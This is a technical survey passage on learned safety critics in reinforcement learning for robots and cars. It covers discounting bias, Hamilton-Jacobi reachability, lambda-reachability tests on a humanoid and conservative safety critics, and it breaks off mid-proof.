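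They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- In "drunk spider", an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a long way round. It fell in only 1% of cases while learning, and all the methods in the comparison eventually performed well.
- A four-legged robot called Minitaur practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning. Plain SAC, after the same practice, fell about three times as often.
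- A robot hand with 24 joints practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it an eighth further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC performed the task better.

The other methods included Geibel and Wysotzki's older approach of adding the risk estimate to the reward. Srinivasan and colleagues concede that their agent could be too cautious on the cube task. The figures also exclude falls during practice, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot, so the method helps avoid failures only where failures during practice do little harm.

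In another experiment, on the bridge task, the agent walked around the pits when the threshold ε was 0.05 and crossed between them when it was 0.2. The threshold therefore controls how much risk the agent accepts, although it is not exactly the failure probability it appears to be.

### Learning the best achievable safety

SQRL's critic depends on how the task policy tends to behave. Huh and Yang instead train a policy purely for safety, so that its failure probability falls towards the lowest possible value, 1 − S\*. They also want the agent to stay reasonably safe during training, which limits how much each new policy may differ from the last.

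The algorithm starts from a baseline policy and proceeds in rounds. In each round it estimates the current policy's failure probability F(s) and the expected number of steps T(s) before the run ends. With a tolerance α of 0.2, a state with F = 0.1 and 50 steps to go has 0.1 of risk to spare, or 0.002 per step. The algorithm takes the smallest such allowance over the current safe set, e, and defines

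L(s) = F(s) + e · T(s)

which is at most α everywhere in that set. The new policy must choose actions so that the expected value of L after each step is no higher than L before it. Since L is never negative and is at least 1 in a failure state, a policy that keeps its average from rising can't fail with a probability greater than the starting value of L, and so not greater than α. Control theorists call L a Lyapunov function. If the estimates are exact, each round keeps every state that was already in the safe set and may add new ones.

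Huh and Yang define the safe set using the safest policy within that limit. This policy explores poorly because it avoids the edge of the known region, so a bad estimate for a harmless state just beyond the edge may never be corrected. They therefore collect data with a second policy, the least safe one that the same limit allows.

In one example, five squares, a to e, lie in a row. The agent knows that moving left from a, b or c is safe. It has never visited d or e, so it assumes that both lead to failure. From c, the safest policy always moves left and learns nothing new. The exploring policy moves right with probability α, which would keep the risk within the tolerance even if d were fatal. If the agent comes back unharmed, it can add d to the safe set.

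In the first test, a point moved along a line under limited and partly random acceleration, and dynamic programming supplied the true safe set for comparison. After 100 rounds of a million steps each, the exploring version found 44% of the true set on average, against 34% for ordinary Q-learning without safeguards. The second test used neural networks and a two-jointed robot arm that had to keep its tip within a band. The method wrongly marked 4.1% of all states as safe with exploration and 5.2% with the Lyapunov limit alone, while the baseline wrongly marked 7.3%. Results with exploration varied widely across ten runs, the best of which found 77.7% of the true safe set.

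Even on a problem with two state variables, and after 100 million steps, the method missed more than half of the states from which safety was achievable. Such misses are expected, because a policy that is not yet the safest gives only a lower bound on S\*. The method also wrongly marked some states as safe, which has other causes, such as the coarse grid and errors in the networks.

### How discounting hides distant failures

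With γ below 1, the recursion no longer yields a probability. Suppose the first failure comes N steps from now. The failure state has the value 1, the state before it γ, the one before that γ², and so the present state gets γ^N. If the agent never fails, the value is 0. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this quantity, γ^N, under the name constraint decay function. They define it for deterministic systems, and *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes it on those grounds from a safety critic, which estimates a probability in a random environment. But when N is random, the discounted recursion gives the average of the same quantity:

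D^π(s, a) = E[γ^N]

This is what the critics of SQRL and Recovery RL learn whenever their discount is below 1.

Li and colleagues interpret D by supposing that after every step, the run ends with probability 1 − γ for some unrelated reason. D is then the probability that the agent fails before the run ends. With γ = 0.99, the run would end after about 100 steps on average, so later failures mostly don't count toward D.

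It follows that discounting always errs towards optimism. If the agent fails at step N, then γ^N is at most 1. If it never fails, γ^N is 0. In every run, therefore, γ^N is no larger than a marker that is 1 for failure and 0 for survival. Averaging over runs gives

E[γ^N] ≤ P(N is finite) = F^π(s, a)

with equality only if every failure happens immediately. The same holds for the best policy. The safest policy has a discounted value of at most F\*, and the lowest discounted value of any policy can only be smaller still. One minus the discounted optimum is thus still an upper bound on achievable safety, but a looser one than S\*.

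The gap can be large. If the tolerance is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the agent is certain to fail in 230 steps, the critic's correct output is 0.99^230, or about 0.099, so the state passes as safe. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that failure is 23 seconds away. The next table shows the same calculation for the settings that Srinivasan and colleagues (first two rows) and Huh and Yang list for their experiments.

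| Task | γ | Tolerance | Certain failure passes as safe from | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge between lava pits | 0.65 | 0.1 | 6 steps away | 30 steps |
| Four-legged robot | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 steps away | 500 steps |
| Two-jointed arm | 0.999 | 0.2 | 1,609 steps away | 300 steps |
| Point on a line | 0.9999 | 0.2 | 16,094 steps away | 1,000 steps |

In the arm and point tasks, runs are too short for the critic's estimate of an inevitable failure to be discounted below the tolerance. The critic for the four-legged robot, by contrast, can only flag failures a few steps ahead. That may be enough for a robot that can catch itself within a few steps, but it would be little use to a heavy vehicle with a long braking distance. The discounting also makes the threshold experiment on the bridge harder to interpret, because raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.2 has two effects. At γ = 0.65,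 the agent accepts a higher risk of falling at the next step, and it also accepts actions that lead to inevitable failure 4 or more steps later, rather than 7 or more.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two actions by their probability of failure. Suppose one action fails with probability 0.2 at the next step and is otherwise safe forever, while another leads to certain failure in 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the first has a discounted value of 0.198 and the second 0.134, so an agent that minimises this value picks the second, even though it is certain to fail.

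Researchers accept these errors because discounting makes learning far more stable. Each application of the discounted recursion multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. Li and colleagues note that the undiscounted recursion generally lacks this property, called contraction. For example, a cart that stays parked has the same next state as its present one, so without discounting the recursion requires only that F equal itself. If the network's estimate starts at 0.5, the target is also 0.5, and no amount of data will correct it. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.495, then about 0.490, and the estimate shrinks toward the correct value of 0.

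In theory, a user can keep the stability and avoid the bias by checking only whether the value is exactly 0. Yang and colleagues show that γ^N is 0 if and only if the agent never fails, whatever the discount. But a trained network rarely outputs exactly 0, so in practice the user needs a threshold above 0, and states where failure is distant again fall below it.

Another option is to change what the labels mark. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup policy on whether it reaches, without a violation, a small region where a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe. With these labels, discounting makes the estimate cautious. A late arrival counts for less than an early one, so the value understates the chance of reaching safety. Discounting also encourages the policy to get there quickly. However, someone must first find such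 a region and prove it safe, and the full method requires the machine's equations of motion.

### Dropping the discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the failure labels and give up the discount. They object that there is no simple rule for choosing a threshold to suit a given γ, and that a set of states which is only approximately safe may not be safe at all. They consider a deterministic environment with a finite number of actions, where each action in each state either leaves a way to avoid failure forever or doesn't. Their critic b therefore has only two values, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and must satisfy

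b(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

In words, an action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The operation on the right-hand side is the binary Bellman operator, and any b that it leaves unchanged is a fixed point.

Because the operator is not a contraction, it can have many fixed points. The paper's main theorem shows that all of them are useful except the one that marks every action unsafe. Any other fixed point marks at least one action as safe. Taking a safe action always leads to a state that also has a safe action, since otherwise the equation would have marked the first action unsafe. No failure state has a safe action, because every action there has the value 1. An agent that starts in a state with a safe action therefore never fails as long as it takes only actions marked safe.

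The collection also contains every state from which the agent can enter it without failing first. This is because the equation gives the value 0 to any action that leads into the collection without failing, and a state with such an action belongs to the collection.

The exception is the solution that marks everything as unsafe, which Castellano and colleagues call spurious. It satisfies the equation because each action is unsafe if everything after it is unsafe. An exact solution can therefore reject safe states, but it can't accept an irrecoverable one, because following the actions marked safe from there would then avoid a failure that no policy can avoid. A discounted critic errs in the other direction, by overestimating safety.

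The researchers exclude the spurious solution, which marks every state as unsafe, by giving the critic a few examples that they know to be safe, such as states close to a resting point or runs of a controller already known to work. One such example is enough to rule that solution out. By the theorem, every state from which the agent can safely reach the example must then be marked safe too. The example does not constrain states with no route to it, however. If a cart could be in either of two rooms with no door between them, a safe example in one room would still allow a solution that marks the whole of the other as unsafe.

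The training procedure treats the problem as classification. The agent chooses at random among the actions currently marked safe. After every ten runs, the algorithm uses the equation to label the recorded steps, then trains the network on the unsafe steps and the known-safe examples until it classifies them all correctly. Because the labels depend on the network, training may change some of them, so the algorithm recomputes the labels and trains again until the network's predictions match them.

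Castellano and colleagues tested their critic on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques and known-safe examples near the upright position. They compared it with a critic trained on distance to failure with a discount of 0.9999. Over five training runs, their critic had fewer failures during learning and was safe in almost every test run afterwards. The distance-based critic matched that safety only with a strict threshold, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

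The pendulum's state consists of only an angle and a speed. The theorem requires the equation to hold in every state, but the network satisfies it only on recorded steps. The all-or-nothing label also suits deterministic machines far better than random ones, because the paper's definition, like that of Hans and colleagues, allows no risk of failure, however small.

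## Training a critic from distance to danger

A critic that learns from safety margins can learn from runs in which nothing goes wrong, because the margin changes at every step, while a failure label changes only when a failure happens. If one cart stops a centimetre short of the line and another stops 5 metres short, both runs are labelled "did not fail", but their margins differ. The critic estimates the safety value V\*(s), which is the worst margin that occurs from state s onwards under the best policy.

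Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes this same quantity. Its name comes from a partial differential equation that describes how the value changes in continuous time. In separate time steps, and without disturbances, the equation becomes

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

In words, the worst margin from here on is either the present margin or the worst margin after the best action, whichever is lower.

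With a model of the machine, a computer can solve this equation by setting V equal to l everywhere and then repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state. For the cart 5 metres from the line at 4 metres per second, the estimate goes from 5 to 2, then to 0, then to −1, where it stays. Each round extends the estimate one second further into the future, and after three rounds it includes the cart's 1-metre overshoot.

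Every round has to cover a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart's distance and speed need 10,000 points, and six variables need a trillion. A humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom would need 10^74 points for its posture, not counting speeds. A learned critic replaces the grid with a neural network and updates the network only on sampled states.

### Why the exact update may never settle

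The repeated update finds the right answer only from a suitable starting point. Suppose the margin l(s) is at least −10 everywhere and every estimate starts at −20. The lower of l(s) and −20 is always −20, so the update never changes the estimates. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) that any sufficiently low constant solves the equation. A grid method avoids this problem by starting from l(s), but a neural network starts from random weights, and errors during training can push its estimates towards a wrong solution.

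In a deterministic environment, these wrong solutions never overestimate how safe a state is. Suppose V solves the equation exactly and the agent starts in s and always takes the action with the highest V. By the equation, V in each state is no higher than the margin there or V in the next state. V therefore never falls during the run, and every margin on the run is at least V(s). The best policy's worst margin, V\*(s), must then be at least V(s). The binary critic of Castellano and colleagues has the same bias.

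Like the undiscounted recursion for failure labels, the update is not a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by 5 in the next state, the updated estimates for the current state may also differ by 5, because taking the minimum and maximum does not always shrink the difference.

### Discounting the margin

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored contraction with a discount factor:

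V(s) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

As with failure labels, one can read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step. If the run ends, only the current margin counts. Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the difference between two sets of estimates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting point.

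That solution, V_γ, is never below the true value. To see this, apply the discounted update once to V\*. Since V\* solves the undiscounted equation, the minimum on the right is V\*(s), and the result is

(1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · V\*(s) ≥ V\*(s)

because the present margin can't be lower than the worst margin from now on. Raising the estimates that go into the update never lowers what comes out. A second update therefore can't bring the result back below V\*, and neither can any later one. Repeated updates converge to V_γ, so V_γ(s) ≥ V\*(s) in every state.

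Every truly safe state thus keeps its safe rating, but some irrecoverable states get one as well. Take a state where the margin is +1 now and drops to −1 forever after n steps, whatever the agent does. Its true value is −1. After the drop, the discounted value is also −1. One step earlier it is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, and each further step back multiplies the distance from 1 by γ, which gives

V_γ = 1 − 2γ^n

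With γ = 0.99, this value is about −0.01 at 68 steps from failure and just above zero at 69, where the critic's exact solution rates a doomed state as safe. Those 69 steps take about 7 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, but only 0.7 seconds for one that makes a hundred, which may be less time than the machine needs to stop.

The margins themselves also matter. If the margin is m before the drop and −d after it, the value is m − (m + d)γ^n, which leads to very different horizons:

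| Margin before and after | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, then −1 | from 10 steps away | from 96 | from 954 |
| +1, then −1 | from 69 | from 693 | from 6,932 |
| +1, then −10 | from 239 | from 2,397 | from 23,978 |

The table shows when the critic starts to rate a state as safe even though failure is certain. The hardest case is a robot in open space, with a large margin now and a shallow violation ahead. An engineer can reduce this bias without changing the true safe set by capping large positive margins or making failure margins more negative.

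Real margins usually shrink gradually, which makes the error smaller. For the cart 5 metres from the line, full braking gives margins of 5, 2, 0 and −1, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted value is −0.90 instead of −1. At γ = 0.9 the value is −0.05, and at γ = 0.89 it becomes positive, so the critic would wrongly classify the cart as safe.

Akametalu and colleagues had discounted margins differently a year earlier. They take the highest margin L that can occur anywhere, subtract it from every margin so that none is positive, shrink the later ones, and add L back:

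L + max over π of min over t of γ^t · (l(sₜ) − L)

Shrinking a negative number brings it closer to zero, so this value can't be below the true one either. For a drop from +1 to −1 with L = 1, the result is again 1 − 2γ^n. But with L = 10, the drop already counts as safe from 10 steps away, even though the agent's own margin is only 1.

Terms such as "conservative" and "under-approximation" can make the direction of this bias unclear. Control theorists often compute the unsafe set, and a discounted critic makes that set too small. This under-approximation is optimistic because it makes the safe set too large. Proofs that a discounted safe set is conservative usually concern problems that involve more than avoiding failure, such as reaching a goal.

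### Adding a goal reverses the error

In a reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach a goal region without failing on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted equation to such problems. With signs converted so that higher is better, let g(s) be a goal margin, positive inside the goal region and negative outside. Their equation is

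W(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ l(s), g(s) } + γ · min{ l(s), max{ g(s), max over a of W(s′) } }

Without the discount, W is positive only if some policy reaches the goal before any failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that, with the discount, the states rated successful always lie inside the set where such a policy exists, and grow towards that full set as γ approaches 1. They note that the earlier safety-only equation lacks this guarantee.

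Both discounted equations mix in the score that the agent would receive if the run ended now. Ending early helps when the only aim is to avoid failure, because it prevents later failures, but if the agent still has a goal to reach, ending early counts as not reaching it. In the proof, the avoid-only score l(s) is at least the true value, while the score with a goal, min{l(s), g(s)}, is at most the true value, so the inequality reverses.

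Discounting can also cause the opposite error to the one in the earlier example, making the critic reject a state from which the agent is certain to succeed. Suppose the safety margin is always +1, and the goal margin is −1 for n steps and +1 from then on. The true value is +1, but the discounted value is 2γ^n − 1, which is negative at γ = 0.99 when the goal is 69 or more steps away.

A reach-avoid rating also differs from a safety rating in that it measures whether the agent can reach the goal without failing first. An agent that can stay safe forever but can't reach the goal gets a negative value. Conversely, as Hsu and colleagues note, a state can count as successful even if failure is inevitable after the goal. The rating implies lasting safety only if the agent can stay safe once it reaches the goal, which is why Yun and colleagues chose a provably safe region as the goal for their backup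 policy.

The proof covers exact solutions, which neural networks don't reach. When Hsu and colleagues solved a two-variable problem on a grid, the successful set stayed inside the true one at every discount. Their networks made errors near the boundary, and in harder problems they often predicted success from states where the learned policy then failed. The false-success rate was 6.6% for a simulated car that could turn sharply, 7.9% for one that turned more slowly, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. Simulating the learned policy from each state, instead of relying on the network's prediction, removed false successes for the two cars, but this requires an accurate simulator.

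Choosing γ involves a compromise in training too. Hsu and colleagues found that training was extremely slow and learned the values poorly when γ started as high as 0.99, so in some experiments they started it at 0.8 and repeatedly halved the gap between γ and 1.

When outcomes depend on chance, the best way to pursue a goal safely may depend on more than the present state. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) maximises the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of failure within a limit. In one of its examples, an agent can wait safely or make attempts until one either reaches the goal or fails. With the paper's parameter at 0.1, repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 0.9 and fail with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit on failure is 0.09. An agent that follows the same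 rule at every visit can never make an attempt, because any nonzero chance of trying at each step eventually leads to failure with probability 0.1. The agent can stay within the limit by choosing at random, once at the start, either to keep trying (with probability 0.9) or to wait forever. It then fails with probability 0.09 and reaches the goal with probability 0.81. A critic that scores only the present state can't represent this policy, because the right action depends on the earlier random choice.

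### Disturbances as an opponent

To cover the worst disturbance, such as a gust or a slippery patch of floor, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis adds an opponent who sees the agent's action and picks the disturbance d within fixed limits:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) }

From 7 metres at 4 metres per second, the braking cart rolls for three seconds and stops 1 metre short of the line. If a slope can push it up to half a metre further in each of those seconds, it may end half a metre past the line. The state's value drops from 1 to −0.5, so the state is no longer in the safe set.

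To learn this value, many methods train a second policy that chooses the disturbances. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training is unstable because the controller and the disturbance policy adapt to each other while both depend on a value estimate that is also changing. Feng and colleagues instead consider a fixed number of steps and train backwards from the last one, where the value equals the margin. They divide these steps into windows, and each completed window supplies fixed targets for the window before it.

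Feng and colleagues also avoid training two policies against each other. For many machines, the control and the disturbance enter the equations of motion linearly, so the best choice for each is usually an extreme, such as full braking. The method tries the highest and lowest setting of each control and disturbance, compares the resulting values, and uses the better setting as a training example. They report accurate values on problems with up to 80 state variables and more stable training than earlier learned methods. The method requires the machine's dynamics, at least as a simulator, and known limits on the disturbance. The worst-case value does not cover disturbances beyond those limits, such as an unusually strong gust.

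### λ-Reachability: looking many steps ahead

The discounted critics so far learn from single time steps. If a humanoid robot stumbles and falls 50 time steps later, the fall takes about 50 rounds of updates to affect the estimate for the stumble. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by training the critic on the worst margin over a longer stretch of a recorded run.

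For each training example, the method draws a random number of steps n. With signs converted so that higher is safer, the target is

y = min{ lₜ, lₜ₊₁, …, lₜ₊ₙ₋₁, b }

where b stands for everything after those n steps. With probability δ^n, b is the critic's current estimate for the state n steps ahead. Otherwise b is the highest margin possible, so it never determines the minimum and the target depends only on recorded margins.

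The parameter λ controls how long a stretch of steps the method considers. The stretch continues after each step with probability λ, so it averages 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 2 at λ = 0.5, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The parameter δ controls how much the critic relies on its own estimates. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and any fixed δ gives the correct value as λ approaches 1.

At λ = 0, every stretch is one step long, and the average target is the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues with δ in place of γ. In their equation, γ controls both stability and accuracy, so raising it reduces the bias but also slows convergence. λ-Reachability controls stability and accuracy separately. The following table shows the results of both methods for a margin that drops from +1 to −1, assuming training finds the exact solution.

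| Method | Share of an error that can survive one update | Certain failure passes as safe |
|---|---|---|
| One step, γ = 0.99 | 99% | from 69 steps away |
| One step, γ = 0.999 | 99.9% | from 693 |
| λ = 0.99, δ = 0.99 | 50% | from 167 |
| λ = 0.999, δ = 0.99 | 9% | from 798 |

The bias remains optimistic because whenever the target leaves out the critic's later estimate, it also leaves out any failure after the recorded stretch. As part of their convergence proof, Chen and colleagues show that the solution never exceeds the true danger, using a sign convention in which higher values mean more danger.

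The longer stretches of a recorded run contain only the actions that one policy took, so their worst margin describes that policy's safety. The one-step equation with a maximum over actions can account for better actions that the policy didn't take. λ-Reachability has no such maximum, so it estimates the safety value of a given policy, which may be far below V\*.

#### Tests on a humanoid robot

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained a walking policy and then recorded how it responded to disturbances. In simulation, the robot walked on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and among moving obstacles. The margin depended on the robot's height and tilt and, in the obstacle task, also on its distance from the obstacle and contact with it.

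One study compared three ways to train the critic. The first used λ-Reachability with both parameters set to 0.99, and the second used the one-step discounted equation with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. The third fitted the critic directly to the worst margin in each complete run. This works well in controlled tests but requires runs that show how every danger turns out.

In each cell below, the left number is the average share of the available warning time that the critic used. A critic scores 100% if it warns from the start of a run that ends in a violation. The right number is the share of states leading to a violation that the critic rated as safe.

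| Task | λ-Reachability | One-step training | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | >99.9% / 0.2% | 22% / 49% | >99.9% / 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 98% / 6% | 22% / 60% | 99% / 3% |
| Obstacles, simulated | 99% / 6% | 23% / 60% | >99% / 2% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 81% / 20% | 62% / 45% | 84% / 20% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 74% / 31% | 14% / 72% | 80% / 23% |

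A critic that always predicted danger would get perfect scores on both measures, so the size of a critic's errors matters too. On simulated flat ground, the mean squared error of the predicted margin was 0.09 for λ-Reachability and 1.04 for one-step training. Among obstacles, the errors were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.18 respectively.

The length of the stretch made most of the difference. As λ fell from 0.99 to 0.5 on simulated flat ground, the share of warning time dropped from over 99.9% to 57%. At λ = 0 it was 26%, close to the one-step baseline. Lowering δ to 0.5 while keeping λ at 0.99 reduced the share only to 82%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of one-step training to the slow spread of information about failures. The discount may also have contributed, since both short-horizon critics could miss distant falls even after perfect training, and the experiment doesn't separate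 the two causes.

On the real robot, the critic still missed between a fifth and a third of the states that led to a violation. Long stretches also lost their advantage on flat ground, where λ = 0.5 gave 84% of the warning time and λ = 0.99 gave 81%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long horizon depends on predictable motion, whereas the robot's body sensors were noisy. In the tests with balls, which followed smooth paths and were tracked by motion capture, λ = 0.99 gave 74% of the warning time and λ = 0.5 gave 49%.

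All these figures come from finite recordings. When a run ended without a violation, Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot would have stayed safe afterwards. Their evaluation would therefore count a slow drift towards a fall as safe if the recording ended just before the fall.

### Comparing learned values with numerical solutions

On problems with only a few variables, a learned critic can be checked against a solution computed on a grid. Fisac and colleagues did this for their discounted equation in 2019. A group at Delft University of Technology did the same in two 2026 papers, each with a formula that aims to remove the discount's bias altogether.

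Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier discounted values don't represent the true safe set exactly. They return to summing scores over time instead of using the worst margin. In the version for avoiding failure, the agent scores zero at every moment outside the failure region and a negative amount at every moment inside it. Because the discount gives each moment a positive weight, the best policy's total is zero if the agent can avoid failure and negative if it can't. Standard reinforcement learning software already works with discounted totals, so it can be used with this sum. On a classical benchmark, the learned values converged towards those of a grid method.

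El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the worst margin and discount each margin directly. In the safety convention, their value is

max over π of min over t of γ^t · l(sₜ)

Multiplying by γ^t can't turn a negative margin positive, so the sign again identifies the true safe set. The update is also a contraction. El-Hajj and colleagues report close agreement with numerical solutions, including where the values change sign.

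Akametalu and colleagues had considered this formula in 2018 and rejected it, because discounting shrinks a positive margin more the later it comes. Over an unlimited horizon, the lowest discounted margin of every safe state tends to zero, however far the agent stays from danger. An irrecoverable state 690 steps from a margin of −1 has a value of about −0.001 at γ = 0.99, which a trained network can't reliably distinguish from 0. The constraint decay function of Yang and colleagues and the sum of Solanki and colleagues have the same weakness.

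Agreement with a grid solution is also evidence of a critic's accuracy only for problems small enough to solve on a grid. Nobody can compute such a solution for a 37-joint humanoid, so Chen and colleagues had to judge their critic by recorded runs.

### Learning from recorded emergency manoeuvres

A car that swerves around an obstacle on a slippery road can avoid the collision and still spin out of control. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines both dangers in one margin. The margin depends on the gap between the car and the obstacle, each modelled as a rectangle, and on how far the car is from the limit of stable handling.

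Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 avoidance tests in a production car. Jiang and colleagues mirrored and shifted the recordings to produce about 4.4 million training steps, with collisions in about 35% of the trajectories. They trained the critic on this fixed data with the discounted equation and γ = 0.99, so training required no trial and error on the road.

When a critic is trained on fixed data, taking the maximum over all actions is risky because the network may give a high safety score to a violent steering movement that no driver tried, and the data contains nothing to correct it. Jiang and colleagues instead train a separate estimate of each state's value using only the recorded actions. An error has weight 0.8 if the recorded action scores higher than the current estimate and 0.2 if it scores lower, so the estimate settles closer to the best recorded actions than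 to the average one. It describes what good driving within the data can achieve, which may be less than the car's true limit.

As the car's speed rose from 10 to 15 metres per second, the learned unsafe region extended further in front of the obstacle, because the car needed more distance to brake or steer away.

Jiang and colleagues then used the critic as a cost when training a steering policy in simulation. The policy avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in every run across ten random seeds. When they replaced the critic's forecast with the current margin, the policy still avoided every collision but completed the manoeuvre in only 70% of runs. This comparison isolates the benefit of forecasting, although ten seeds is a small sample.

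On a real low-grip surface, at about 15 metres per second and with the car's electronic stability control off, the learned policy and a conventional planner both avoided the obstacle. The learned policy did so more smoothly, with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 metres per second against the planner's 1.24 and a largest steering angle of about 5 degrees against 11. The evidence is one reported comparison with a stationary obstacle. The theory behind the critic allows for the worst disturbance, but the training targets use the next state that the sensors recorded. The critic therefore reflects the road conditions in the tests, and a patch of ice slicker than any in the data could make its estimates too optimistic.

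## Which way the estimate errs, and how training corrects it

Discounting makes a critic too optimistic even when training finds the exact solution. Training adds further errors because it fits a neural network to a limited number of noisy examples. Most of these errors make states look safer than they are, but some make them look more dangerous.

### Untried actions, lucky estimates and rare failures

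A critic also rates actions missing from its data, such as the violent steering that no driver tried in the emergency-avoidance tests. It rates them by extending the pattern in the recorded steps, almost all of which are labelled "did not fail", so untried actions usually look safe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes the extreme case of an agent that has never seen a failure. Nothing in its data separates risky actions from harmless ones, so it can wrongly treat untried actions as safe. A critic can also err in the other direction, as SQRL's did early in training when it rated almost every action as likely to fail.

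Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to give a value that is too high, an error known as overestimation bias. Suppose ten actions in a state all have an achievable safety of 0.8, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 0.9 unless all ten are low, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The recursion for S\* passes this highest estimate back to the previous state. If ten actions there all lead to the first state, and their estimates have the same noise, the highest is now almost always 1.0, which implies no risk of failure when the true risk is 20%.

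The bias grows with the number of actions. If all actions are equally safe and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the safety of the action that looks safest is overestimated by an average of 0.03 with two actions, 0.08 with ten, and 0.13 with 100. Lim and colleagues note that the problem is worst in large or continuous action spaces.

A critic that rates the current policy has no maximum in its training target, but the bias returns when the agent uses the critic to pick actions. The lowest of many estimated failure probabilities is likely to be an underestimate. This may partly explain why the robot arm in EigenSafe did worse with its top-ranked action than with its tenth.

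Rare failures usually make a critic optimistic. Suppose an action fails once in 100 tries on average, and the agent has tried it 50 times. The probability that it has not failed yet is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and in that case the estimated risk is zero. If it has failed once, the estimate is 0.02, twice the true risk. An agent that underestimates the risk keeps taking the action until a failure corrects the estimate, but an overestimate can last because the agent avoids the action and collects no more evidence.

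When a critic of achievable safety overestimates S\*, its output is still an upper bound, though a looser one than S\* itself. An underestimate is not an upper bound.

### Conservative Safety Critics: pessimism on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter these optimistic errors by training the critic to overestimate danger. Their critic outputs a failure probability F(s, a), for which lower values mean safer. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers estimates of reward for actions missing from the data, and reverse its sign so that it raises estimates of failure. Training minimises

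α · (E[F(s, a_data)] − E[F(s, a_π)]) + ½ · E[(F(s, a_data) − target)²]

where a_data is the recorded action, a_π is an action that the current policy would take in the same state, and the target is the usual bootstrapped one. The second part is the ordinary loss. The first part pushes F up for the policy's actions and down for the recorded ones, and the weight α sets how hard it pushes. Where the policy chooses actions as often as they occur in the data, the two pushes cancel.

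In a simple case we can work out the result exactly. If the critic stores a separate number for each action, the loss is lowest when

F(s, a) = target + α · (π(a) / β(a) − 1)

where π(a) is how often the policy takes the action and β(a) is its share of the records. Take the robot in state C, with α = 0.1, records that are half careful and half hurried steps, and a policy that now hurries 80% of the time.

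| | True failure probability | Trained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried step | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Careful step | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Average over the policy's choices | 0.44 | 0.476 |

The average estimate rises, so the critic overestimates the policy's overall risk. But the estimate for the careful step drops below its true value, because that step is less common under the policy than in the records. The extra term guarantees pessimism only on average, although the agent later uses the critic to judge single actions. For an action that is very rare in the records, the formula gives a huge estimate, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the output at 1.

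This critic is designed to overestimate the chance of failure, so its safety score is intended as a lower bound. In the example, it estimates the policy's safety at 0.524, below both the policy's true safety of 0.56 and the 0.8 achievable from state C. A low score may therefore result from the policy's behavior, missing data or deliberate bias, not only from a dangerous state.

#### Choosing actions

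During training, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether F is at most a threshold ε. In practice it draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest F, even if none passes. After each round of training, the algorithm sets

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the failure probability that the designer allows per run. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the settings for the main comparison, ε is only 0.0003 even after a round without any failures. If the recent failure rate exceeds 0.03, ε is negative and no action can pass. The rule will then simply pick the lowest of up to 100 estimates, which brings back some of the selection bias that the extra loss term is meant to offset.

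#### The bound on failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update of the policy, with high probability,

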